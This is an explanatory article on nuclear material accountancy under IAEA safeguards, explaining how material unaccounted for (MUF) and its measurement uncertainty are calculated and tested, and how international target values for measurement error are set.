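# Testing material unaccounted for against the loss of a significant quantity

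## The material balance and the loss it has to reveal

Nuclear material accountancy is the practice of keeping records of uranium, plutonium and thorium and checking them against what is physically there. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna uses it in inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept inspection of all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. These inspections and the rules around them are called safeguards. Their main purpose is to detect diversion, which means a state taking material from a civilian plant to make a bomb.

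The rules come from a model agreement that the IAEA's governing board adopted in 1971, usually known as INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 28 gives the objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. Paragraph 29 makes accountancy "a safeguards measure of fundamental importance", complemented by seals and cameras. Under paragraph 30, the inspectors' technical conclusion is a statement, for each accounting area, of how much material is unaccounted for over a given period, "giving the limits of accuracy of the amounts stated". The subject involves so much statistics because inspectors have to state those limits. The drafters assumed that some material would be unaccounted for and that nobody would know exactly how much.

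### Closing a balance

Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues (2019), in *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, compare the method to balancing a bank account. The opening balance plus deposits, less withdrawals, should equal what is in the account at the end of the month. An important difference is that the amount of plutonium in a plant can be known only as accurately as it can be measured, whereas bank deposits are known to the cent.

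A material balance area, the counterpart of the account, is a plant or part of a plant with a boundary drawn so that the operator can determine both what crosses it and what is inside. Most facilities are a single area, but a large reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium, usually needs several. Reports to the IAEA do not include movements inside an area, so the balance can show that material is unaccounted for in the area but not at which machine it went missing.

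From time to time the operator takes a physical inventory: a sum of measured or estimated quantities for every batch on hand. The time between two of these is the material balance period. Meanwhile the ledger gives a second figure, the book inventory, which is the last physical inventory plus everything that has since come in, less everything that has gone out. In the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* the book inventory is the material that should be present. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the difference between the two figures:

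MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Here PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the sum of increases, Y the sum of decreases and PE the physical inventory at the end. US regulators call the same quantity the inventory difference.

Suppose a small plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium. It receives 400 kg, ships 410 kg as product and sends 3 kg to waste. The book inventory is 120 + 400 − 410 − 3 = 107 kg. The operator then cleans out the process and measures 105 kg, so MUF is 2 kg. A positive MUF is an apparent loss and a negative one an apparent gain. The next period starts from the measured 105 kg. If the missing 2 kg was in a pipe and comes out during that period, the next balance will show a gain of 2 kg, other things being equal. This is one reason to look at the running total of MUF over several periods as well as at each balance.

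X and Y include nuclear production and loss as well as physical transfers. Reactors produce plutonium, and some plutonium is lost through radioactive decay. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of 14.35 years, so about 4.7% of it decays each year. If a store held 1,000 kg of plutonium, one tenth of it plutonium-241, it would contain about 4.7 kg less plutonium after a year even if none were removed. The bookkeeper has to record this decrease as a nuclear loss, or it will appear in MUF.

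When material moves between areas, the receiver first records the delivery at the shipper's figure and then measures it. If the shipper declared 100 kg in a drum and the receiver finds 95 kg, the shipper/receiver difference is 5 kg. The receiver enters this difference as a separate inventory change, which makes the ledger match the receiver's measurement. The difference is therefore not included in the receiving area's MUF. Inspectors have to test it separately, because a state could remove material in transit and hope that the loss would be mistaken for a disagreement between two laboratories' measurements.

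### Sealed items and loose material

How seriously to take 2 kg depends on the type of plant. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) distinguishes item facilities from bulk handling facilities. At an item facility, such as most reactors and fuel stores, all the material stays in individually identifiable units, such as fuel assemblies, that nobody opens. At a bulk handling facility, the material is a liquid, gas or powder, or comes in small pieces, such as fuel pellets, that are not individually identified. Reprocessing, enrichment, conversion and fuel fabrication plants are bulk handling facilities, although a fabrication plant may keep its finished assemblies in a separate area and count them as items.

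In an item area, MUF should be zero even if the figures on the labels are wrong. If a fuel assembly contains 50 g less plutonium than its papers show, the operator adds the same wrong figure to the ledger on arrival, uses it in the inventory and subtracts it on departure, so the error cancels exactly. A nonzero MUF therefore comes from something other than measurement, such as a clerical mistake or a missing assembly, and the operator has to find the cause.

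In a bulk area, the balance would be exactly zero only by coincidence, because it subtracts one set of measurements from another and each has its own errors. Plutonium arrives as a solution in a tank, where the operator measures its volume and takes a sample for the laboratory. It leaves as oxide powder in cans, which the operator weighs and samples in a different way, or as scrap and waste. An inspector should therefore expect some MUF, positive in some years and negative in others.

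### What ends up in MUF

Measurement error always contributes to MUF. Its expected size is written σMUF, the standard deviation that MUF would have from measurement error alone if no material were missing.

Hold-up is the material that stays in filters, pipes and process equipment after shutdown. Operators recover some of it when they change a filter or clean a vessel. Some sticks to the walls of fixed piping and comes out only when the plant is dismantled. Under IAEA rules, the operator must declare hold-up as part of the physical inventory. But the operator mostly has to estimate it from a model of the equipment, with larger uncertainties than for an ordinary accountancy measurement. Any hold-up the model leaves out appears as a loss.

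Waste raises a similar difficulty because plutonium spread thinly through a drum of gloves and rags is hard to measure, and any that leaves unmeasured adds to MUF. The waste entry can also hide a diversion. Rosenthal and colleagues describe a state that takes good product and overstates the plutonium in its waste by the same amount, so that the books balance. Safeguards specialists call such entries MUF tuners. A MUF close to zero is therefore weak evidence that nothing was diverted unless someone has checked the waste figures independently.

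Mistakes such as a transposed digit or a drum entered twice can also contribute to MUF. The IAEA excludes them when it estimates measurement error, so σMUF does not cover them, and a single bad entry can make MUF look alarming until someone finds the mistake.

Theft or diversion also contributes to MUF, but only if the removal is unrecorded. The operator enters a known theft in the ledger as a loss, under Y, so it does not add to MUF. A state can exploit this by taking material, correctly declaring what remains and letting the shortfall appear in MUF, where it hopes the shortfall will be attributed to measurement error. This is called diversion into MUF. Since the declaration is correct, inspectors who remeasure every can will find that each one agrees with the records.

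The inspector sees only the sum of these contributions. The 2 kg in the example could be hold-up. It could also be 8 kg of stolen plutonium offset by 6 kg of measurement error, which is unlikely if σMUF is 1 kg and quite possible if it is 5 kg. Partly for this reason, Rosenthal and colleagues think that paragraph 30 may overemphasize MUF. Another reason is that a dummy item or an unreported activity on camera can reveal a diversion that the balance does not. But if a state takes loose material and accounts for the rest honestly, the shortfall that appears as MUF is the only sign of the diversion in the accounts.

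### How much, and how soon

INFCIRC/153 gives no figures for "significant" or "timely", but the IAEA has since adopted some. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It includes an allowance for material lost in conversion and machining, so it differs from a critical mass. The goals for timely detection are based roughly on how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon, assuming it has already built the workshops and tested everything else.

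| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, not in irradiated fuel | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more), not in irradiated fuel | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
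| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 12 months |

The uranium figures refer to the mass of the isotope, not of all the uranium. In reactor fuel enriched to 4%, 75 kg of uranium-235 comes with 1,800 kg of other uranium, so a thief would have to take nearly two tonnes. A loss of 8 kg of plutonium is much smaller and therefore easier to overlook.

These goals are still in use, though the IAEA may relax them for states where it has found no sign of undeclared activities. The IAEA (2025) reported that it wrote to Iran on 30 July 2025 to remind the government that the goal for one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium was one month, and that verification of Iran's stock was therefore overdue.

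Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be reduced by a factor of about eight. Cochran cites Natural Resources Defense Council estimates that a technically capable state could build a one-kiloton weapon with 1 kg of plutonium. Cochran also objected that the one-month detection goal is longer than a state would need to make a weapon's parts, and too short for diplomacy to stop it. Rosenthal and colleagues partly agree. They call it generally accepted that a weapon is feasible with less than one significant quantity, and cite a US Department of Energy document that gives 4 kg of plutonium as hypothetically enough. The 8 kg figure is therefore better understood as a planning figure than as the minimum needed for a weapon. To detect a loss of 4 kg as reliably as a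 loss of 8 kg, a plant would have to halve the uncertainty of its material balance.

Even a loss of 8 kg is hard to detect at industrial scale. A model reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year in 200 input batches of 40 kg each, so one significant quantity is a fifth of a batch, or 0.1% of annual throughput. Cochran put the inventory difference of reprocessing plants at about 0.5 to 1% of throughput, which for the model plant would be 40 to 80 kg a year, or five to ten significant quantities. Cochran concluded from figures like these that a state with a large plant could divert one significant quantity in about a month without detection.

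Only the part of MUF that nobody can predict or explain can conceal a loss, so that inference is slightly too quick to treat the usual size of MUF as the amount that could be hidden. A plant whose MUF is 40 kg every year for a known reason could conceal less than one whose MUF varies by 40 kg in either direction. Still, the comparison shows why a fraction of a percent in the measurements matters.

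### False alarms and missed losses

Because a plant will report some MUF even when no material has been diverted, an inspector needs a rule for when MUF is cause for concern. The inspector usually sets a threshold before seeing the result. If MUF exceeds it, the test signals a loss and an investigation begins.

The false alarm probability is the chance that the test signals a loss when nothing is missing. The detection probability is the chance that it signals a loss when a stated amount is missing, so a detection probability is incomplete without the amount. A test that detects a loss of 20 kg almost every time may detect a loss of 2 kg hardly more often than it raises a false alarm.

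An example from Rosenthal and colleagues illustrates the second idea, although the chance in it comes from sampling rather than measurement error. A store holds forty cans that should each contain about 2 kg of plutonium, but the state has emptied four of them, removing one significant quantity. An inspector who only counts the cans will find all forty. One who opens a single can at random has a 10% chance of finding an empty one. Opening eighteen raises the chance to about 92%, and opening all forty makes it certain, but few inspectorates would accept the time that takes.

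Planners usually allow a false alarm probability of 5% and ask for a detection probability of 90 to 95% for the loss of one significant quantity. At 5%, a plant that closes one balance a year and has had no diversion will set off a false alarm about once in twenty years, and twenty such plants will together produce about one a year. Even that rate may be too high, because each alarm means asking a government where its plutonium went. The IAEA glossary gives 1% as its example of a suitably small false alarm probability. With a detection probability of 90%, one in ten diversions of a significant quantity would still go undetected.

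Neither figure has the basis in physics that the significant quantities are at least meant to have. The aim is to deter, but Rosenthal and colleagues point out that it is hardly feasible to determine what a given government would regard as a risk. In practice, the IAEA sets detection probabilities between 20% and 90%, depending on the type of material.

Raising the threshold makes false alarms less likely but makes missing a real loss more likely. Whether any threshold can meet both targets for a loss of 8 kg of plutonium depends on how large σMUF is relative to that amount.

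## How measurement errors add up in a balance

A statistician works out σMUF by starting from the error in a single measurement and following it through the additions and subtractions of the balance. The usual model for one measurement is

measured = true × (1 + S + R)

where S is the systematic error and R the random error, both as fractions of the true amount. Nobody knows the value of S or R in a particular measurement. The operator knows only roughly how large such errors tend to be, and the model expresses this with two normal distributions centred on zero, with standard deviation s for the systematic error and r for the random error. R takes a new value at every measurement, whereas S keeps the same value until someone recalibrates the instrument.

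Suppose s and r are both 0.3% and S happens to be +0.2%. Readings of a 10 kg batch then scatter by about 0.03 kg around 10.02 kg. If the operator measured the batch a hundred times, the average would be close to 10.02 kg, and the operator could not tell from the readings that the true value was 10 kg.

A figure such as 0.3% usually combines several errors. For a tank of plutonium solution, the operator calculates the amount of plutonium by multiplying the measured volume by the concentration that the laboratory finds in a sample. When the errors are small, the relative errors of the factors add. If the errors are also independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add too. Random errors of 0.2% in the volume, 0.1% in the sampling and 0.2% in the analysis give a combined error of √(0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04) = 0.3%.

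Whether an error counts as random or systematic depends on which measurements the statistician is adding up. An IAEA statistical manual (1982) gives the example of six fuel pellets, three sent to one laboratory and three to another. An error peculiar to the first laboratory is systematic for its three results but affects only half of the six. The manual calls this a short-term systematic error. Errors can also change category as results pass from one user to another. Croft and Burr (2021) point out in *Essential Statistical Concepts* that a random error in the value assigned to a calibration standard may become systematic for every measurement that relies on that calibration.

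### Adding up the batches

Suppose an operator measures 100 batches of 10 kg under one calibration, with s and r at 0.3%. The measured total is

1,000 + 1,000 × S + 10 × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R₁₀₀) kg

S multiplies the whole 1,000 kg, so the systematic error has a standard deviation of 3 kg. The random errors partly offset one another, since some are positive and some negative. Each has a standard deviation of 0.03 kg, or a variance of 0.0009 kg², so a hundred of them have a variance of 0.09 kg² and a standard deviation of 0.3 kg. The combined standard deviation is √(9 + 0.09) = 3.01 kg, so the random error adds very little. Measuring every batch twice would double the laboratory's work and reduce the combined standard deviation by about 7 grams.

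For a total X in n equal batches, the variance is X²(s² + r²/n). Under the rule in the IAEA manual, one squares the quantities and then sums them for random errors, but sums them and then squares the total for systematic errors. If a plant processes more batches of the same size, its random error grows with the square root of throughput and its systematic error grows in direct proportion to throughput. In the model plant, with 200 batches of 40 kg a year, the same percentages would give the input measurements alone a random error of 1.7 kg and a systematic error of 24 kg, which is three significant quantities.

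The random part is small only if the calculation treats each batch as a separate measurement. Applying the 0.3% random error to the 1,000 kg total, as if it were one measurement, would give a combined error of 4.2 kg instead of 3.01 kg. Treating unequal batches as equal causes a smaller mistake in the other direction. In *Uncertain to Unambiguous*, a guide from the nuclear fuel company Westinghouse, Coleman (2023) recommends summing the squared mass of every item, because dividing the squared total by the number of items gives too low a figure unless the items are nearly identical. If half of the 100 batches held 5 kg and half held 15 kg, the random error would be 0.34 kg, compared with 0.3 kg for equal batches.

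### From totals to σMUF

The variance of the decreases Y has the same form as that of the increases X. Although Y is subtracted in the balance, the variance of Y is added, because an error in the product measurements is as likely to widen the gap between the two totals as to narrow it.

The two inventories behave differently if the operator measures both with the same instruments under the same calibration. The systematic error is then S × PB in the opening inventory and S × PE in the closing one, and the balance subtracts one from the other, leaving S × (PB − PE). Squaring this gives

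s²(PB² + PE² − 2 × PB × PE)

The last term accounts for covariance, which measures how far two errors move together. Here it reduces the variance because both inventories are wrong in the same direction. Suppose a vessel holds 50 kg at the start and 48 kg at the end, and s and r are both 1%. The systematic error is then 1% of the 2 kg difference, or 0.02 kg, whereas it would be 0.69 kg without the covariance term. The random errors at the two inventories are independent, so they still combine to 0.69 kg.

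If the plant has one measurement system for increases, one for decreases and one for inventories, the whole formula is

σMUF² = X²(sX² + rX²/nX) + Y²(sY² + rY²/nY) + (PB − PE)²sP² + (PB² + PE²)rP²/nP

The letter after each s, r and n shows which system it belongs to, and nP is the number of equal batches in each inventory. A plant with several kinds of product or waste has a term for each. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, which documents an accountancy program, gives a derivation with the same structure but treats each total as one measurement, so the program's users have to reduce the random error themselves to account for the number of batches.

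The IAEA manual works through a simplified reprocessing plant that takes in 400 kg of plutonium between two inventories. Before each inventory the operator cleans out the process, so little is left in the vessels. The contributions to the variance are:

| Part of the balance | Systematic (kg²) | Random (kg²) |
|---|---|---|
| Input, 40 batches of 10 kg | 3.10 | 0.48 |
| Product, 18 batches of 22 kg | 2.18 | 0.66 |
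| Waste, 16 batches of 0.25 kg | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Inventories, 10 vessels each time | cancels | under 0.001 |

The variances add up to 6.68 kg², so σMUF is 2.6 kg. For a single input batch, the random error (0.109 kg) is more than twice the systematic error (0.044 kg), but over 40 batches the systematic error contributes more than six times as much variance. Eliminating every random error in the plant would lower σMUF only to 2.3 kg, while halving the systematic errors would lower it to 1.6 kg.

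### Recalibrating during the year

A new calibration gives S a new value, so it limits how much material any one systematic error affects. If the operator of the 100-batch plant recalibrates every 25 batches, each calibration covers 250 kg and contributes an error of 0.75 kg. The four independent errors combine to 1.5 kg, half of the original 3 kg. The systematic error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of calibrations. If the operator recalibrated before every batch, it would fall to 0.3 kg, because it would then be a random error.

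The gain is smaller if part of the error remains after recalibration. Croft and Burr note that using the same reference items each time leaves a longer-term correlation between the results. If the 0.3% combines an error of 0.2% from the reference standard with one of 0.22% from setting up the instrument (the variances add), four calibrations would leave a systematic error of 2.3 kg. Further calibrations could not bring it below 2 kg without a better standard.

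In the IAEA's example of a plant that makes mixed uranium and plutonium oxide fuel, the operator recalibrates some analytical methods during the year. Long-term systematic errors still account for 64% of the variance of MUF, short-term ones for 31% and random errors for 4%. According to the manual, an instrument's error can also shift without a recalibration, so the maintenance log alone is not enough to determine how long a value of S lasted.

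Recalibrating between the opening and closing inventories can also increase the error in the balance, because the systematic errors in the two inventories no longer cancel. In the single-vessel example, the systematic error would rise from 0.02 kg to 0.69 kg. Frequent calibration helps a plant with a large throughput and nearly empty vessels, but a plant that holds a large stock and processes little of it may be better off keeping the old calibration until after the closing inventory.

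### Why one balance affects the next

Each period's closing inventory is also the next period's opening inventory, so measuring it 1 kg too low creates a false loss of 1 kg in the first balance and a false gain of 1 kg in the second. Measurement error therefore tends to push neighbouring values of MUF in opposite directions, and Coleman expects the values for a healthy plant to form a saw-tooth pattern around zero.

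Suppose the random error in each inventory has a standard deviation of 1 kg, and the inputs and outputs of each period together add an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1 kg. Each balance then has a variance of 3 kg², from two inventories and one set of flows. Two neighbouring balances share one inventory error with opposite signs, so their covariance is −1 kg² and their correlation is −1/3. If the flow errors were negligible, the correlation would be −1/2, the strongest that a shared inventory can produce when all inventories are measured with equal precision.

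A shared calibration error offsets the saw-tooth pattern. If the 1 kg flow error came entirely from a calibration that stayed in use, it would have the same sign and size in both periods and contribute a covariance of +1 kg², making the correlation in this example exactly zero. With larger flow errors of this kind, the correlation would be positive, and a plant that had lost nothing could show an apparent loss several periods in a row.

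The covariances matter when someone adds up MUF over a year or more. Each intermediate inventory appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so its error drops out of the total. According to the IAEA manual, a three-year MUF is completely independent of the inventories taken in between. Coleman describes a simpler practice at a Westinghouse plant, where staff set limits on the running total by adding the variances of the individual balances and taking the square root. This treats the balances as independent and gives 6 kg for twelve periods like those above. The correct figure would be 3.7 kg if the flow errors were independent from period to period, and 12.1 kg if they all came from one calibration. Coleman recommends the practice because anyone can follow it, but the test is weak when its limits may be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

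### Where the model can fail

The manual's tests treat MUF as normally distributed. The usual justification is that a sum of many independent errors tends towards a normal distribution, however the individual errors are distributed. But in the IAEA's reprocessing example, two systematic errors, one for input and one for product, contribute 79% of the variance. Each takes a single value for the whole period, so two terms dominate the sum, and whether MUF is normal depends largely on how the calibration errors are distributed. This matters most for a false alarm probability as low as 1%, which depends on the far tail of the distribution. Sandia's documentation argues that over long enough periods even biases behave as random errors. That is reasonable for a plant's record over many calibrations, but it does not apply to a balance closed under a single calibration.

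The independence of errors at different measurement points is just as uncertain. Suppose 1,000 kg enters a plant and 1,000 kg leaves, each measured with a systematic error of 0.3%. If the two errors are independent, they contribute 4.2 kg to σMUF, but if one instrument under one calibration measures both streams, the errors cancel. A plant that measures its input as a solution and its output as a powder is closer to the independent case, though its two laboratories may use the same reference standard, which can correlate their errors. Croft and Burr call it bad practice to assume that covariances are negligible without a supporting analysis.

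The model also makes every error proportional to the amount of material. Many scales instead have a fixed error in grams, whatever the load. In one of the IAEA's examples, a scale has a systematic error of 0.4 g, which is trivial for one container but adds up to 0.31 kg over 768 containers. Packing the same material into containers half the size would double the total error, because it would double the number of weighings. For such instruments, the manual replaces the amount of material in the formula with the number of weighings. Another approximation is that relative errors add when measured quantities are multiplied or divided, which holds for errors up to about 5 to 10%. This suits product measurements, but the errors for hard-to-measure waste can exceed that limit.

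σMUF is an estimate because the values of s and r come from limited data. With ten comparisons against a standard, for example, the estimated standard deviation is itself uncertain by about a quarter. According to the IAEA manual, the actual standard deviation of MUF can never be known, and the calculated one is highly unlikely to equal it exactly.

### When σMUF leaves something out

Each error source in the formula adds to the variance unless it cancels, so leaving one out makes σMUF too small. Croft and Burr contrast two ways of estimating a method's error. An analyst can combine all the identified error sources or measure how far the method's results scatter around known values. The scatter is typically larger than the combined estimate, and the unexplained excess is called dark uncertainty. It arises partly because instruments in a working plant have error sources that a laboratory evaluation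 does not cover.

In the IAEA's mixed-oxide example, σMUF is 3.3 kg when the incoming oxide powder is analysed in a laboratory. If the operator instead records a fixed plutonium content of 87.5% for all the powder, the error in that figure applies to the year's entire input of about 1,540 kg, and σMUF rises to about 4.8 kg. Someone who treated the fixed figure as exact, which the manual lists as a common mistake, would leave out this error and calculate only 2.8 kg.

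Underestimating σMUF raises the false alarm probability. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, an inspector sets the threshold at 4.7 kg, which is 1.645 times the calculated σMUF. If the actual standard deviation is 4.8 kg, MUF will exceed that threshold about 16% of the time with nothing missing. The proportional increase is larger for tests with a lower nominal false alarm probability. If the actual standard deviation is twice the calculated one, a nominal 5% becomes 21% and a nominal 1% becomes 12%.

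Coleman sees some omissions from σMUF as useful because, if the calculation covers only measurement error, human mistakes, unmeasured losses and thefts are more likely to exceed the limit, which is meant to detect them. This is a good reason to leave out causes such as material left in equipment. It does not justify leaving out a measurement error, because that would cause false alarms and investigators would look for a loss that never happened.

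Errors that make σMUF too large are at least as serious, because they raise the threshold and hide real losses. A sealed fuel rod that leaves the plant at the weight recorded in the opening inventory cancels out of MUF, so it must be left out of σMUF too. When Coleman tested a model without removing such items, σMUF for uranium-235 was nearly 150% too high.

### Simulating many histories of one plant

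A real plant produces only one sequence of balances, which is too few to show how often a test would raise a false alarm. Sandia's program MAPIT, the Material Accountancy Performance Indicator Toolkit, generates as many sequences as the user wants. The user supplies the true flows and inventories over time, usually from a computer model of a plant, and values of s and r for each measurement point. For each simulated history, the program draws one value of S per measurement point and a new value of R at every time step. It multiplies the true amounts by 1 + S + R and calculates the balances, producing a table with a row for each history and a column for each balance period.

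For the 100-batch plant, one history might have S at +0.2% and a measured total near 1,002 kg, and the next might have S at −0.4% and a total near 996 kg. The spread down a column of the table estimates σMUF, and the correlation between two columns shows how neighbouring balances affect each other. To estimate a detection probability, the user removes some material from the true flows, runs the simulation again and counts how many histories exceed the threshold. The number of histories limits the precision. An estimate of a 5% false alarm probability has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 histories and 4.4 points with 25.

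The simulated plant can handle calibration differently from the real one. *MAPIT User's Guide* (Shoman, 2024) explains that the program kept each S fixed for the whole data set. A setting for the calibration period was planned for the following year, and until then users could imitate recalibration by splitting the data. Without that step, a simulation of the 100-batch plant with four calibrations a year would give a systematic error of 3 kg instead of 1.5 kg. Some inventory errors would also cancel in the simulation but not in the real plant. The program draws errors only from the distributions the user enters, so any source of error the user overlooks will be missing from all 1,000 histories.

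## International target values for measurement uncertainty

Calculating σMUF requires values of s and r for every measurement point in the plant. The operator could supply them, but a state planning a diversion would have a motive to exaggerate them, because a larger σMUF can hide a larger loss. Inspectors therefore need independent figures for how accurately a competent plant can weigh a container or analyse a sample. The IAEA publishes such figures as international target values (ITVs).

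The current edition is the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022). Each target value gives a random and a systematic relative standard deviation for a single determination, which is one laboratory's result for one sample or one instrument's result for one item. If a chemist repeats an analysis three times and reports the average, the average is the determination. The values describe what a typical plant laboratory or an on-site inspector should achieve in routine work. A specialist laboratory may do better under ideal conditions.

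The IAEA describes ITVs as a "motivating goal". They are not legal limits, but they carry some legal weight. Paragraph 55 of INFCIRC/153 requires a plant's measurement system to conform to the latest international standards or equal them in quality, and the IAEA lists the ITVs among those standards in its glossary. An operator can miss one target without breaking a rule, but would presumably struggle to show compliance with paragraph 55 after missing most of them by a factor of three.

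### From a chemists' list to a continuous review

A working group of analytical chemists in the European Safeguards Research and Development Association (ESARDA) proposed the first target values in 1979. They covered destructive analysis, in which a laboratory uses up a small sample to find out how much uranium or plutonium it contains. The group revised the list in 1983 after consulting plant laboratories, and published another version in 1987 with the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management, a professional society. The 1988 edition added random sampling error, which for some materials is far larger than the laboratory's own error.

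Evaluators still had no agreed uncertainty figures for scales, tanks or radiation detectors. The IAEA brought specialists together in 1991 to provide them, and its 1993 edition was the first called ITV. It covered weighing, volume measurement and non-destructive assay, which measures the radiation from an item without taking a sample. Norman, Binner and Balsley (2019), in *International target values(ITV) 2020*, write that the 1993 values came mainly from safeguards measurements at plants worldwide. The 2000 and 2010 editions covered more methods.

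For the next edition, the IAEA divided the work among groups of outside experts, who met online for two and a half weeks in 2021. The new edition appeared in September 2022 as Revision 1.1 of the technical report STR-368. The experts also proposed ending the ten-year wait between editions. *International Target Values* (Krzysztoszek, Berlizov and colleagues, 2024) describes the continuous review that followed, in which a network of more than 100 experts can add or change a value whenever needed. So far only the procedure seems to have changed, and the September 2022 tables still appear to be current.

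The 2022 edition has many gaps for a continuous review to fill. The appendix on how to use the tables was still in preparation. The table for measuring uranium or plutonium mass with gamma rays has values only for the fuel plates and rods of research reactors. Its rows for filters, hold-up and scrap drums are empty, although these are the items for which an inspector has most reason to doubt the operator's figure.

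### Some values from the 2022 tables

All the figures below are relative standard deviations in per cent. Each total is the square root of the sum of the squares of its components. The IAEA does not give a total for sampling.

| Measurement | Random | Systematic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic balance, up to 20 kg | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Volume in an accountability tank, new large plant | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
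| Volume in an accountability tank, older plant | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| Sampling of reprocessing input solution | 0.3 | 0.2 | – |
| Sampling of plutonium nitrate solution | 0.2 | not yet defined | – |
| Plutonium by isotope dilution, hot cell | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Plutonium by isotope dilution, glove box | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Plutonium by hybrid K-edge, spent fuel solution | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Neutron counter, can of plutonium oxide | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
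| Sampling of dirty mixed-oxide scrap | 10 | not yet defined | – |

An accountability tank is the vessel in which the operator measures each batch for the accounting records. In isotope dilution, a chemist adds a known amount of a plutonium isotope that is scarce in the sample, lets the two mix and measures the ratio of the isotopes in a mass spectrometer. If the chemist adds 1 mg of plutonium-242 to a sample with none of its own, and the mixture then contains two atoms of plutonium-239 for each atom of plutonium-242, the sample held about 2 mg of plutonium-239. Spilling some of the mixture afterwards doesn't affect the result, because the ratio stays the same. The input solution of a reprocessing plant is so radioactive that chemists have to analyse it behind heavy shielding in a hot cell, and the targets for this work are looser than those for purified plutonium in a glove box. They are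 looser still, at 0.3% for each error, if the laboratory has to dilute the sample first.

The hybrid K-edge method is quicker than isotope dilution, but its total error for plutonium is more than three times as large. An X-ray beam through the solution gives the uranium concentration, and the X-rays that the solution emits in response give the ratio of uranium to plutonium. The method takes only three measurements of 1,000 to 3,000 seconds each, with no chemistry.

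Dirty scrap is so uneven that a small sample from one part of a container may differ from the average by 10%, and laboratory analysis cannot correct for that difference. A neutron counter avoids the problem by measuring the whole container at once. For dirty mixed-oxide scrap, the 2022 targets for one such counter are 5% random and 1% systematic error. The counter therefore gives a more accurate result than laboratory analysis of a sample, even though it is a less precise instrument.

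### From paired measurements to a target value

Inspectors at a bulk plant choose some items at random and measure them again. Each of these items then has an operator's value and an inspector's value, and the IAEA has collected such pairs for more than 30 years. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) explains how analysts use these pairs to estimate measurement errors. An inspection lasts about a week and happens once or a few times a year. The model assumes that each party's systematic error stays the same during one inspection and takes a new value at the next, while the random error changes from item to item.

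Suppose inspectors visit three times and measure three items each time. The differences between operator and inspector, in per cent, are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 at the first visit, −0.3, −0.1 and 0.1 at the second, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 at the third. Within each visit the differences have a variance of 0.04, so the random error has a standard deviation of 0.2%. The averages of the three visits are 0.7, −0.1 and 0.3, with a variance of 0.16. Random error alone would give these averages a variance of 0.04/3 = 0.013. Subtracting this leaves 0.147, so the systematic error has a standard deviation of 0.38%. This is a simple case of analysis of variance, which divides the total scatter into a part within groups and a part between them.

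The differences in this example average 0.3% overall, but this average does not affect the result. An error that persisted through every inspection would shift all three visits equally and leave both estimates unchanged. An error that both parties shared, for instance from a common reference material, would not appear in the differences. The IAEA intends ITVs to cover every source of error, including unknown ones, but paired data can show only errors that differ between the parties and change from item to item or visit to visit. Detecting a persistent disagreement requires another method, such as a test of the average difference.

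Both estimates combine the operator's and the inspector's errors. To separate them, analysts use a method that Frank Grubbs published in 1948. The cans in a store hold different amounts, so the operator's and the inspector's readings rise and fall together from can to can. Their covariance estimates the true variance of the contents, because only the contents are common to both. If the operator's readings have a variance of 101 g², the inspector's have a variance of 109 g² and the covariance is 100 g², then random error accounts for 1 g² of the operator's variance and 9 g² of the inspector's, which correspond to standard deviations of 1 g and 3 g.

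In this example, the method estimates the operator's error by subtracting 100 from 101. With a few dozen cans, neither figure is accurate to one per cent, so the estimate is unreliable and can even be negative. In simulations by Bonner and colleagues with five inspections of ten items each, the estimate of the operator's random error was uncertain by 8 to 37%, depending on the shape of the error distribution. The estimate of the systematic error, which usually matters more for σMUF, was uncertain by about 50%. Bonner and colleagues propose a Bayesian version that rules out negative variances and can include prior knowledge, such as an expectation that the operator's laboratory is more accurate than the inspector's portable instrument. The method also assumes an honest operator. If the operator falsified declarations, the differences would change and the analysis would treat the effect as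 measurement error.

ITVs use data from many plants over many years, so they should be more stable than an estimate from five inspections. Analysts remove outliers before calculating the values, so the values describe measurements that went normally. Expert groups then compare the estimates with experiments and their own judgement, and agree on final figures.

The final figures look more like the result of consensus than of calculation. The 2022 table for plutonium content has 13 rows, and in 11 of them the random and systematic values are identical. Separate estimates of two different errors would be unlikely to agree so often. This matters little for judging a laboratory's performance, but it does matter for calculating σMUF. An entry of 0.2% is probably best read as somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3%.

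### When field data scatter more than theory predicts

Estimating errors from paired data is a top-down method, because it starts from the observed scatter without identifying its causes. A bottom-up method starts from an equation for the measurement, assigns an uncertainty to each quantity in it and combines them. The 0.3% for a tank of plutonium solution in the previous section was a bottom-up estimate that combined errors in volume, sampling and analysis.

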